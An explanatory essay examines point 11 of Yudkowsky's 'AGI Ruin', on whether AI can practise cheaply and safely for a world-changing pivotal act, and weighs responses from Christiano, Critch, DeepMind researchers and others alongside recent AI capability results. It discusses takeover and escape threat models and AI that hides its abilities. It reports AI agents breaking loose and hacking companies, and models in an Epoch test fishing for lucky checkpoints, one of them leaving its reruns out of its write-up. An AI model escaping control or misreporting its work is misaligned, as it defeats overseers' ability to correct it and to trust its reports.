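# Point 11 of "AGI Ruin": the argument that an AI cannot practise safely and cheaply for a world-changing task

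## What point 11 claims and how the argument runs

"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published in June 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, hosts a later edition with a new introduction. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In 43 numbered points, Yudkowsky argues that if companies build such systems with anything like current methods, the systems will almost certainly kill everyone on Earth once they are much more capable than people. He argues that researchers will not have the hundred years and unlimited retries that might let them make such systems safe.

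Developers make an AI system good at a task largely by having it try that task, or a very similar one, an enormous number of times. In point 11, Yudkowsky claims that the task on which human survival depends does not allow this kind of practice, so a system would have to do it competently and without catastrophe after training only on other tasks.

### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score, in which behaviour that scores well grows stronger. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that the company DeepMind presented in 2017, is an unusually clean example. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned with no human games to copy. They began with a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and set those numbers at random.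 Training then ran in a loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it looks ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network's current judgement, and chooses from what this search turns up.
2. When the game ends, the rules of Go settle who won. The score is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. An optimization procedure adjusts the parameters, so that the network predicts winners more accurately and favours the moves that the search favoured.
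4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The quantity that the procedure in step 3 tries to make small is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's actual result and v is the network's prediction of it, so the first term grows with the size of the error. The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with those from the search, π. The last term penalises large parameters θ, and c sets how strongly. No term penalises losing a game. In each game of self-play one side loses, and that defeat is as useful for training as the other side's win.

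An *attempt* is one try at a task during training, after which the system is scored and adjusted. (Strictly, each adjustment of AlphaGo Zero drew on a batch of positions from many recent games.) Yudkowsky calls these "training runs" in point 11, but engineers generally use that term for training a whole model. Silver and colleagues carried out two training runs in the engineers' sense, one with 4.9 million games and one with 29 million. Yudkowsky means the games, since he goes on to talk of "failed tries" at the same kind of task, and nobody would propose training a million separate models.

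The *training distribution* is the range of situations and tasks on which developers train a system. AlphaGo Zero's famous victories fell well within its training distribution, because the board and the rules were the same as in practice and only the opponent and the time per move differed. *Out-of-distribution generalization* means behaving as well, or in the same way, in situations unlike those in training. A system can do one without the other, so the essay uses two further terms. *Capability* is what a system is able to do, whatever its aims. *Alignment* means that the system pursues what its developers intend. Yudkowsky's standard for it is very low, since he would accept a powerful AGI that had a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

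### The wording and the steps

Yudkowsky begins point 11 by arguing that if a system's abilities do not reach far beyond its training distribution, it cannot solve problems as hard as building nanotechnology, because nobody could afford "a million training runs of failing to build nanotechnology". Nanotechnology here means machines built to atomic precision that can make further machines. He uses it throughout the essay as his standard example of a very hard engineering task.

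Yudkowsky explains in points 5 to 7 why the task has to be so hard. A developer who builds only a weak, harmless system has not stopped anyone else from building a lethal one later. He therefore calls for a *pivotal act*, a deed large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. (MIRI's edition has "pivotal use" in points 6 and 7 but keeps the older phrase in point 11.) A system is *passively safe* if it is too weak to do serious damage even when misaligned; he gives a sponge as an example of a very passively safe object. A *weak pivotal act* is one that a passively safe AI could carry out, and Yudkowsky holds that none exists.

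With these terms in hand, the argument goes as follows:

1. The task that matters is very large: a pivotal act, about as hard as building nanotechnology.
2. Nobody can attempt that task a million times, because attempts are costly, slow, public or irreversible.
3. No cheap and safe task is close enough to it to serve as practice.
4. So a system that succeeds at it must generalize far out of distribution.
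5. So its alignment must generalize as far.

Only the first three steps are premises. Step 4 restates the opening conditional. If a system without far-reaching generalization could not do the task, then a system that does it must have such generalization. Even this step is open to some doubt, because a system might do a large project by *composition*, combining many smaller abilities that it learned on shorter tasks. It would then be less clear how far the system had generalized beyond its training.

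The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least support in the text. In point 11, Yudkowsky says only that people have looked for a setting where an AI could safely and cheaply learn what it needs to save the world, and that nobody knows of one. He comes closer to giving a reason in point 7. Preventing every other group from building AGI means overcoming opponents of roughly one's own strength, so it requires a system that can do things its makers could not work out for themselves, and he thinks no such system would be weak enough to be harmless. This makes the premise plausible but doesn't prove it, and one good counterexample would refute it.

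The move from 4 to 5 also relies on an unstated assumption that developers train alignment on the same tasks as ability, or on tasks no closer to the real one. This seems fair for current methods, because if no one can score attempts at the real task for competence, no one can score them for good conduct either.

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team commented on the whole essay in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, without attributing comments to individuals. They labelled point 11 "Sim to real is hard", after the difficulty in robotics of moving a skill from a simulator to a physical machine. Their summary covers only ability and omits the conclusion about alignment, which is why Yudkowsky makes the point. One member agreed and considered it an instance of point 7. A second accepted that for many important tasks developers will not have millions of runs in a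 safe environment, but rejected the idea of a pivotal act, in effect granting premise 2 and disputing premise 1. The third mostly disagreed, arguing that debate (AI systems arguing against each other before a judge) might provide the missing practice when combined with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.

### Safe practice and cheap practice

Point 11 follows a similar argument and is easily confused with it. In point 10, Yudkowsky requires that practice be *safe*. To train a dangerous system directly, developers would have to let it act, see whether it killed, deceived or corrupted its operators, and penalise it if it did. But the operators could not score the system if it killed them, and would score it wrongly if it deceived them. Developers must therefore train at a level of ability where an unaligned system poses no threat, and hope that the resulting alignment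 still holds at a level where an unaligned system would be dangerous.

One of the DeepMind respondents asked why anyone should rely on this when developers could optimize for what they want in the dangerous setting itself. Developers could not do that for the failures Yudkowsky has in mind, because nobody would survive to do the optimizing. The objection is stronger for lesser failures in the same setting, such as a lie that the operators catch, because people can survive those and correct them.

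In point 11 Yudkowsky adds that practice must be *cheap*, and this requirement would apply even if failures harmed nobody. If an AI tried to build nanomachines in a sealed laboratory where the worst result was a beaker of inert sludge, the worry in point 10 would be gone, but every attempt would still use up materials, instruments and time. Practice can also be cheap but dangerous. A system much more intelligent than any person might only answer questions, at almost no cost per answer, yet he thinks that producing text for humans to read would probably be enough for it to escape their control. Cheaper laboratories would therefore not make a lethal failure correctable, and even with better containment the AI would still have to make the leap from cheap practice to the real task.

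Yudkowsky is more cautious about cost than about safety. He writes that the training environment "probably also needs to be cheaper" than attempting the world-changing task for real.

### What a million attempts cost

Go meets both demands. AlphaGo Zero played its 4.9 million games in about three days, at roughly 0.4 seconds a move, so a million games took about 15 hours. After 36 hours it was already stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and in a match that Silver and colleagues ran after 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Its successor, AlphaZero, was faster. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that it played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours and 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or a million chess games about every twelve minutes.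 They used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so the practice was very quick but not free.

These results are from 2017, and Yudkowsky relies on AlphaZero himself. In point 1 he cites it to show that an AI need not stop at the human level once it has no more human examples to learn from. This was possible because the rules of a board game fit inside a computer program, and point 11 depends on that condition. AlphaZero's designers gave it perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to look ahead, to recognise the end of a game and to score the result. A simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, and playing it is a *checkable task*, meaning one whose result a computer can score quickly, cheaply and reliably. Writing formal proofs and writing programs that come with tests are also checkable tasks.

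In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as the search for new materials. But with a proposed material, unlike a game of Go, someone eventually has to make it and measure it.

In an invented example, each attempt at a laboratory task takes one week and costs $10,000. A million attempts would then cost $10 billion and take a single laboratory more than 19,000 years, or a thousand laboratories working in parallel about 19 years. Time is the bigger problem. A government or a very large company could pay $10 billion, but in point 11 Yudkowsky allows only two years before the next AGI project destroys the world. Finishing within two years would take around 9,600 laboratories with no idle weeks. Matching AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would cost $49 billion and take the original thousand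 laboratories about 94 years.

This calculation assumes a round figure of a million attempts. If a system could learn the task in a thousand, the cost would fall to $10 million, and fifty laboratories could do the work in twenty weekly rounds, each building on the one before. Yudkowsky can hardly rule this out, since he says in point 1 that things much smarter than humans would learn from less evidence than humans require. But the conclusion would still hold, because a system that learned so much from so few attempts must have got most of its ability from somewhere else, and so would still depend on generalization. Its developers would also have had only a thousand chances to correct its aims on that task, instead of a million.

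For some tasks, even a thousand tries are impossible. Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the graphics processors on which developers train AI models. He does not recommend it and calls it a mild overestimate of the power that a pivotal act requires. He imagines nanomachines tracking down the chips across the open world, and remarks, "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs". His reason is that people will notice, and he sets aside what happens if the attempt succeeds or if the system turns out to be misaligned. Spending more would not remove this obstacle. A failed first attempt would also change the task, because the chips' owners would have been warned before the second.

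### A requirement and a forecast

If all three premises are true, anyone who wants an AI to perform a pivotal act needs its alignment to hold far outside the training distribution. Whether it will hold is a separate question, and there are three possible outcomes. The system's ability may fail to carry over, in which case it builds no nanotechnology and the world is no safer than before. Ability and alignment may both carry over, as its developers want. Or ability may carry over without alignment, and then a system that can build nanotechnology is pursuing something nobody intended. Point 11 contains no argument that the third outcome is more likely than the second.

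That argument comes in point 21, where Yudkowsky claims that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". He argues that the world corrects a system's false beliefs wherever it goes, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that fitted the training cases and departs from its makers' wishes elsewhere. Other researchers dispute this, and the DeepMind team listed it among the claims that most divided them. A person can accept every step of point 11, reject point 21, and expect the leap to end well, particularly since Yudkowsky's own standard requires only a fair chance that the system does not kill nearly everyone.

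## How large the task has to be

How much the real task differs from what an AI can practise cheaply depends on how hard the real task is. If a modest task could stop anyone from building a lethal AI, developers might let a weak system try it a million times safely, and the first premise of point 11 would be false. Several of Yudkowsky's critics have disputed that premise.

### Why a modest task would not do

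Yudkowsky's argument assumes a deadline. In point 4 he estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because graphics processors are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. In MIRI's edition of the essay he also says that proposals to use AI "only for X" usually fail. Either X requires an AI that is already dangerous, or X is harmless and does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

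Yudkowsky's example of a harmless task is having GPT-4, then a forthcoming language model from OpenAI, post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. A system could practise this cheaply by writing a million posts for people to rate. But he thinks better arguments online would not stop any competitor.

A weak pivotal act would also have to be something people cannot already do themselves, or they would not need to wait for the AI. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a harmless AI should be able to do any task that people cannot. His argument is a good reason to expect few such tasks, but it assumes that somebody has to overpower the other developers. If persuasion or law can stop them, the AI may have much less to do.

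Some people thought the task was larger than Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs suggests. In a discussion thread that includes *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, one commenter objected that every government would treat the team that melted the chips as an enemy and then rebuild the factories. In this commenter's view, the team would need an AI able to defeat all the world's militaries, and would probably have to govern afterwards. Another commenter agreed that melting the chips would not be enough unless something also prevented new ones, but suggested that propaganda or long-lived nanomachines might do this without military force. If the first commenter is right, the gap between safe practice tasks and the real task is larger than Yudkowsky described in point 11.

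### Many contributions instead of one act

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, replied to the essay in the month it appeared. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that no particular act needs to be pivotal. Aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. He doesn't define "free energy", but it presumably includes insecure computers and untapped ways of making money.

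Some of these contributions look small enough to practise. For example, researchers can stage a deception in a laboratory and repeat it until the demonstration is convincing. Whether small contributions can add up to enough depends on how much they reduce the risk together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance each year that somebody builds a lethal AI. The chance of getting through ten years is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If a collection of modest measures cuts the yearly risk to 5 percent, the chance rises to about 60 percent without any decisive act.

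If the risk of disaster stays at 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through fifty years is below 8 percent. Yudkowsky raises this problem in point 5, where he argues that someone will build the stronger system later. Modest measures are enough in the long run only if the yearly risk keeps falling. If it starts at 20 percent and halves every year, the chance of never having a disaster is about 65 percent. If AI can learn to do alignment research well, that research could plausibly produce such a decline, because one advance can make many later systems safer.

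Christiano also objects to having an AI company gain overwhelming power and then use it for something fairly limited, such as restricting powerful computers, as happens in several of Yudkowsky's examples. That power would also let the company dictate a new world order, so states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly. Preferring this route to ordinary political influence would require extreme confidence about policy details, and he doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident.

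He is not especially hopeful about politics, however. He grants that keeping everyone from building powerful AI requires international coordination of a sort that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much smaller. He says COVID made him less confident that humanity would meet such a challenge. A policy change on this scale would be "an unusual success in historical terms", but he still gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival. The two men largely agree that the political route is hard, but disagree about whether it is harder than building a superhuman system that works safely the first time.

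The eight DeepMind respondents tended to agree with Christiano. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, posted in August 2022, lists point 6, on the need for a pivotal act, among the claims they disagreed with most. They accepted that someone has to end the "acute risk period", but not that a small number of actors must do it through a discrete, unilateral action. One mostly agreed with Yudkowsky, but thought that an understandable strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough. Another thought that humans could do the job instead of an AGI. A third, who disagreed strongly, listed better uses for an AGI, such as explaining the risks of misalignment and devising better regulation, and expected the vast majority of people to support not building the most ambitious systems at all.

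The team was more divided over point 7, the claim that no weak pivotal act exists. One respondent agreed if "pivotal act" means a discrete and powerful action, and another agreed if the aim is to prevent any other AGI from ever coming into existence. A third disagreed, thinking there might be engineering solutions that don't need a highly capable general-purpose agent. One respondent's doubts about point 11 also concerned the idea of a pivotal act.

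The post also identifies the questions behind these disagreements, such as whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work. The answer to that question depends much more on how governments behave than on how neural networks generalize.

### Who should act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against planning such acts in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), two months before Yudkowsky's essay came out. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first successful developer should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities well before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who did not believe in them,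 and they can then help regulate the technology.

Critch adds that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company that meant to disable its rivals would have trouble cooperating with them, and its own staff would come to distrust one another. Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their safety and take more risks to get ahead. If the company acquired a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could interfere. However, he thinks humanity should develop some hardware-destroying tools for emergencies, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, so long as AGI companies are not the ones planning to build them.

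Yudkowsky replied that this sounded obviously impossible in real life. He told Critch to get a ban on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make viruses more infectious or more deadly, which he thought should be vastly simpler. The challenge is fair, because a plan that relies on the world's governments needs some evidence that they can act together. But gain-of-function research is only one case, and governments may try harder against a technology that threatens their own power, as Christiano expects.

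In the same thread as the objection about rebuilt factories, a commenter said that Critch's critics and supporters needed to compare the two routes, not just list the drawbacks of one. The commenter thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success multiple orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for other people's reactions. Critch answered that nobody can judge the act apart from the fear and panic that preparing for it would cause. Neither offered a way to measure the odds.

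Critch then argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that many institutions and states could together reach a "pivotal outcome" piece by piece, without any one of them performing a pivotal act. He admitted that this involves very difficult coordination problems and did not claim that humanity would solve them. He also quoted Yudkowsky's point 7 and called it correct.

One of Critch's examples is a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment running rogue AI agents. In response, Yudkowsky asked whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software for this, who would control the emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank that such things are scary. His questions show that sharing a task among many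 institutions does not make it easy. Critch's process may be safer and more legitimate than one company's coup, but some parts of it could still require an AI more capable than any that people have practised with.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, takes a position between the two. In her review of Christiano's reply, she shared some of his dislike of the term "pivotal act", because it carries many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments. She prefers the term "AI defense system" for a defence against unaligned AI, which leaves open what form the defence takes and whether it comes about in one step or many. She still requires the aligned AI to be capable enough to serve in such a system. That requirement is what matters for point 11, because an AI that must stop hostile superhuman systems cannot practise against real ones beforehand, however gradually its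 makers deploy it.

### If people stop instead

Yudkowsky has since come to hope for a political solution himself. In March 2023 he wrote in TIME that he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, because he thought the proposal was inadequate. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call for an international halt. *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, describes this as a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time".

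In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI draft a treaty for this purpose. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and would have to approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This is a strict limit, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation to train. Members would also track AI chips and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer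 would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A halt of this kind is compatible with point 7, where Yudkowsky was looking for acts that need an AI. He set aside anything people could do right away, which he thought would not work. If governments did manage a halt, people would have done the job that point 11 assigns to an AI, and no AI would have to make the leap from safe practice to the real task while the halt lasted.

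In point 4, however, he had written that if all the powerful actors held back together, this "just delays this time limit", unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped across the Earth. The draft treaty comes close to stopping software progress by banning research. For hardware, it relies on tracking new chips and monitoring their use. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* with "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed." They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that some rogue group would get around the ban.

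The way out they favour is to use biotechnology to make people more intelligent. They are very unsure whether this would succeed, and they want humanity to explore other paths as well. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein might stop believing in ideas that do not work, and so might align a superintelligence without learning from fatal mistakes. The plan could take years or decades, so it cannot be carried out during a race between AI companies.

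Even after a successful halt, someone would have to run a superintelligence for the first time, and no one would have seen how it behaves at that level. But the first task could be smaller. If the ban still held for everyone else, the system would not need to disable its rivals within two years, and its makers could start with modest work and stop if it went badly. Slow practice would also be less of a problem. The thousand laboratories that would need about 19 years for a million week-long attempts would miss a two-year deadline, but they could finish within a halt of several decades. However, the draft treaty would make it illegal to train a large AI on those attempts during the halt. A halt removes the first premise for as long as it lasts, and might weaken it afterwards, but the problem of carrying alignment into untested conditions would remain.

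No halt is in place so far. Scher and colleagues republished their proposal in July 2026 and still said that the political will for it does not exist. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien looked back in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* on a year in which AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI and then hacked other companies. These events are the kind of evidence that Christiano and Critch hoped would move governments, although nobody staged them for that purpose.

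Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, now wants a pause too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on the companies' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." He attaches a narrower condition to the pause than Yudkowsky and Soares do. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he wants companies to hold off until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because a thief could continue the race even after the companies had seen their own systems going wrong. He also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That would leave little time for many modest contributions to add up. He still hopes that AI systems themselves will work out how to control superintelligence, but thinks no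 single current approach has better than even odds of doing so.

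## Whether ability learned on cheap tasks reaches expensive ones

Yudkowsky holds that no cheap and safe task is close enough to a world-changing one to serve as practice for it. Christiano's most direct reply, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, is that developers don't need such a task. He expects the first AI systems that transform the world to train on smaller tasks with short feedback loops. He expects people to then combine these abilities in large collaborative projects, doing much of the work themselves at first and less over time. He thinks Yudkowsky, who pictures a system that practises safe tasks millions of times and then builds nanotechnology, overlooks the kind of system that companies are likely to make.

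This reply to premise 3 is that the task can be broken into parts. A nanotechnology project would include reading papers, writing simulation code, predicting whether a molecule is stable, running instruments and working out why an experiment failed. An AI could practise several of these many thousands of times. If every part is close to something the system has practised, nobody has to find a cheap task that resembles the whole project, and step 4 requires only a series of small leaps.

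Christiano also expects people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can develop nanotechnology. He argues that training strengthens behaviour that looks impressive, so it selects against the systems Yudkowsky often imagines, which hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to cause trouble. However, training can penalise holding back only on the tasks that are scored. Seeing lesser feats first would give developers warning and some experience, but perhaps not a million scored attempts, because the feats just short of nanotechnology may be nearly as slow and costly to try.

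Christiano's third argument concerns Yudkowsky's claim that people could not verify an AI's plan for a pivotal act, since an AI whose plans they fully understood in advance would be much weaker than humans in that field. Christiano calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every area of research and development it is much easier to check a result than to produce it. That is true of proofs and most software, but less true of medicines, where the trials can take longer than the design. A test can also show that a machine works without showing that it does nothing else. One defender of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people might need months or years to understand a nanotechnology design well enough to know that it would attack only GPUs.

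### Where the hard thinking would happen

Nate Soares made the main objection to composition in a reply to Eric Drexler, who has proposed building AI as a collection of specialised services. Soares expects that either the services will lack what is essential to intelligence and be unable to do anything that matters, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.

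The services might fall short of a world-changing task because somebody has to connect their work. A large project needs someone to choose the goal, divide the labour, notice when results conflict and abandon a plan that is failing. This job has no short feedback loop, since the result may not be clear until the project ends. In Christiano's picture, people do this job at first, which limits the project to what they can follow and how fast they can work. An AI that takes over from them will be doing the part of the project it has practised least.

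A commenter on Christiano's reply thought that composition depends on two conditions. First, a group of components has to compete with a single system. The commenter doubted that it could, because people in an organisation exchange far less information than the parts of one brain do. AI agents may have less trouble with this, since they can copy themselves and hand over complete records of their work. Second, the components have to keep receiving the kind of input they were trained on, even when the project as a whole is new. The commenter worried less about this, because developers could detect strange inputs and call in a person. That works if strange inputs are rare, but they might be common in a project to build something nobody has built before.

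Other people accepted that one component would be generally intelligent and tried to confine it. In one such proposal, people and AI systems first write a formal model of the relevant science. A powerful system then does the engineering, and a computer proves that each design meets a formal specification. This makes the engineering checkable in principle, but a design that meets the specification can still fail in the laboratory if the model is wrong. The proposal's defender expected few such gaps, because the first stage would mostly consolidate science that people already understand. A critic replied that the central problem is to build a system that gains understanding its makers lack and does not kill them. The critic also warned against "shell games", in which the source of a proposal's large effects keeps moving from one component to another.

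A related exchange, under a post by Drexler, concerned whether a narrow AI could design nanotechnology without reasoning about minds. If it could, developers might train an AI that excelled at engineering but knew nothing about manipulating people. One commenter asked how anyone knew this was possible, since designing the technologies needed for a pivotal act might require thinking about minds. Yudkowsky answered that physics and existing biology give high confidence that nanomachines are possible. They would be held together by strong covalent bonds, unlike folded proteins, and would be to bacteria as airplanes are to birds. This addresses whether the machines are physically possible but leaves open whether an AI could design them without reasoning about minds. The commenter replied that a machine that copies itself blindly seemed feasible, but one that seeks out computer chips might be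 much harder.

Another participant said that Yudkowsky consistently overlooks the intermediate steps and the large amount of robotic labour. The participant argued that even a superintelligence could not use scattered papers from laboratories with different equipment to simulate the nanoscale and skip the research. If so, people could check a nanotechnology project's progress at many points, and each check would take laboratory time.

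### How errors add up

Checks matter because small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a project has 100 steps, an AI gets each one right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the project. The chance of success is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

Now add a checker that catches a share c of the errors, never rejects good work and allows one retry. With p as the chance of getting a step right on one try, the chance that a step ends well is

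p + (1 − p) × c × p

If the checker catches 90 percent of errors, each step succeeds 99.89 percent of the time and the whole project about 90 percent of the time.

| Share of errors caught | 100 steps succeed | 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |

Better checking therefore matters more as the project gets longer. The figures are too favourable in one respect, because the errors of real systems are not independent. If a model is wrong about some point of chemistry, a hundred copies of it may all make the same error, and another copy that checks their work may miss it.

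AI systems can complete increasingly long steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives these lengths as about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours by spring 2026. But a 50 percent success rate is low for one step of a larger project. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, a system that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. A hundred of those add up to 17 hours of human work, much less than any nanotechnology project would need. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still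 rising quickly and had become harder to measure.

### What AI has done in mathematics, AI research and the laboratory

Mathematical results are among the cheapest to check. In October 2026 OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put full solutions at 63 percent and solutions of special cases at another 27 percent. They report that 42 percent had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They estimate that each result took about three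 hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

The model cannot have learned these solutions by practising the problems, because nobody had solved them. It used ability gained on problems with known answers to solve problems without them, which is strong evidence that training on cheap tasks can produce ability that extends well beyond those tasks. But all the problems were in mathematics, where an attempt at an important problem is about as cheap as an attempt at an exercise. The model also made no publishable progress on about nine problems in ten. That failure rate hardly matters in mathematics, but if each attempt took a week in a laboratory and cost $10,000, as in the earlier invented example, 4,000 attempts would take 77 laboratory-years and cost $40 million.

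Experiments in AI research are slower and noisier. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, or 35 percent on a generous reading. That improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve performance.

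This task had a numerical score, so a score alone is not enough to make a task easy to practise. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. People at Epoch AI had to check every result themselves. In a project made up of smaller tasks, an agent that reports noise as success can pass its error on to every later step. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

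OpenAI's agents do better on shorter assignments from its own researchers, according to company estimates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October 2026, agents finished without human help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the increase does not measure ability alone. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Engineers can test and time such code, so some tasks remain hard even when the results are fairly easy to check.

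Agents have had more trouble when a good result is a matter of judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two cases in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded the work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested a wider set of office tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65 percent on average against the standard that Epoch AI applies to its staff.

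In biology, AI has needed far fewer than a million experiments. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in September 2025 that they had used an AI model to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The company Chai Discovery reported that year that its model had found antibodies for half of 52 target proteins, with at most 20 designs tested for each. Automation can also make attempts cheaper. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to direct more than 36,000 reactions in an automated laboratory, and the cost of making a particular protein fell by 40 percent.

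These results count against any simple claim that nobody can learn an expensive physical task from cheap data. But they depend on the enormous stock of working genomes and proteins that evolution has left for models to learn from. Nanotechnology has no such stock of covalently bonded machines. None of the three projects tried to build such machines, and the new viruses can copy themselves only by using the machinery of a living cell. Premise 3 is therefore much weaker for biology than for the nanotechnology Yudkowsky has in mind.

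### How far training transfers

A reviewer who revisited Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong in 2026 judged Christiano's prediction "very good". As Christiano expected, companies now train models by reinforcement learning on many short tasks, the first large speed-ups came in software engineering, and leading academics work closely with AI. Because people supervise this work and much of it resembles the training tasks, the reviewer concluded that AI can safely contribute more than Yudkowsky allowed. One commenter objected that this concerns fairly ordinary scientific progress, while point 11 is about whether to trust an AGI with a pivotal act. Both can be right, because Christiano foresaw how companies would build and use these systems, but nobody has yet combined them to do anything as hard as developing nanotechnology.

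Commenters also disagreed about how much reinforcement learning in one field improves a model in others. The reviewer thought it helps only a little, since companies spend billions of dollars on practice tasks for particular fields. If training on mathematics also made models good at law and programming, the companies could save most of that money. A commenter replied that training on mathematics alone would soon stop helping even with mathematics, because the model would fit too closely to a narrow set of problems. This commenter thought that nobody can push one skill far ahead of the rest, and that models trained as software engineers also become good lawyers. A third participant sided more with the reviewer, because the training of OpenAI's early reasoning models had carried over strikingly little to other fields. The companies have probably measured the effect, but nobody in the discussion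 had the numbers.

If training transfers widely, cheap tasks may well produce the ability that point 11 requires, along with abilities that nobody intended. If it transfers poorly, an AI will need to practise in each expensive field separately. How well training transfers matters for alignment research, which Christiano hopes AI will speed up enough to make a pivotal act unnecessary.

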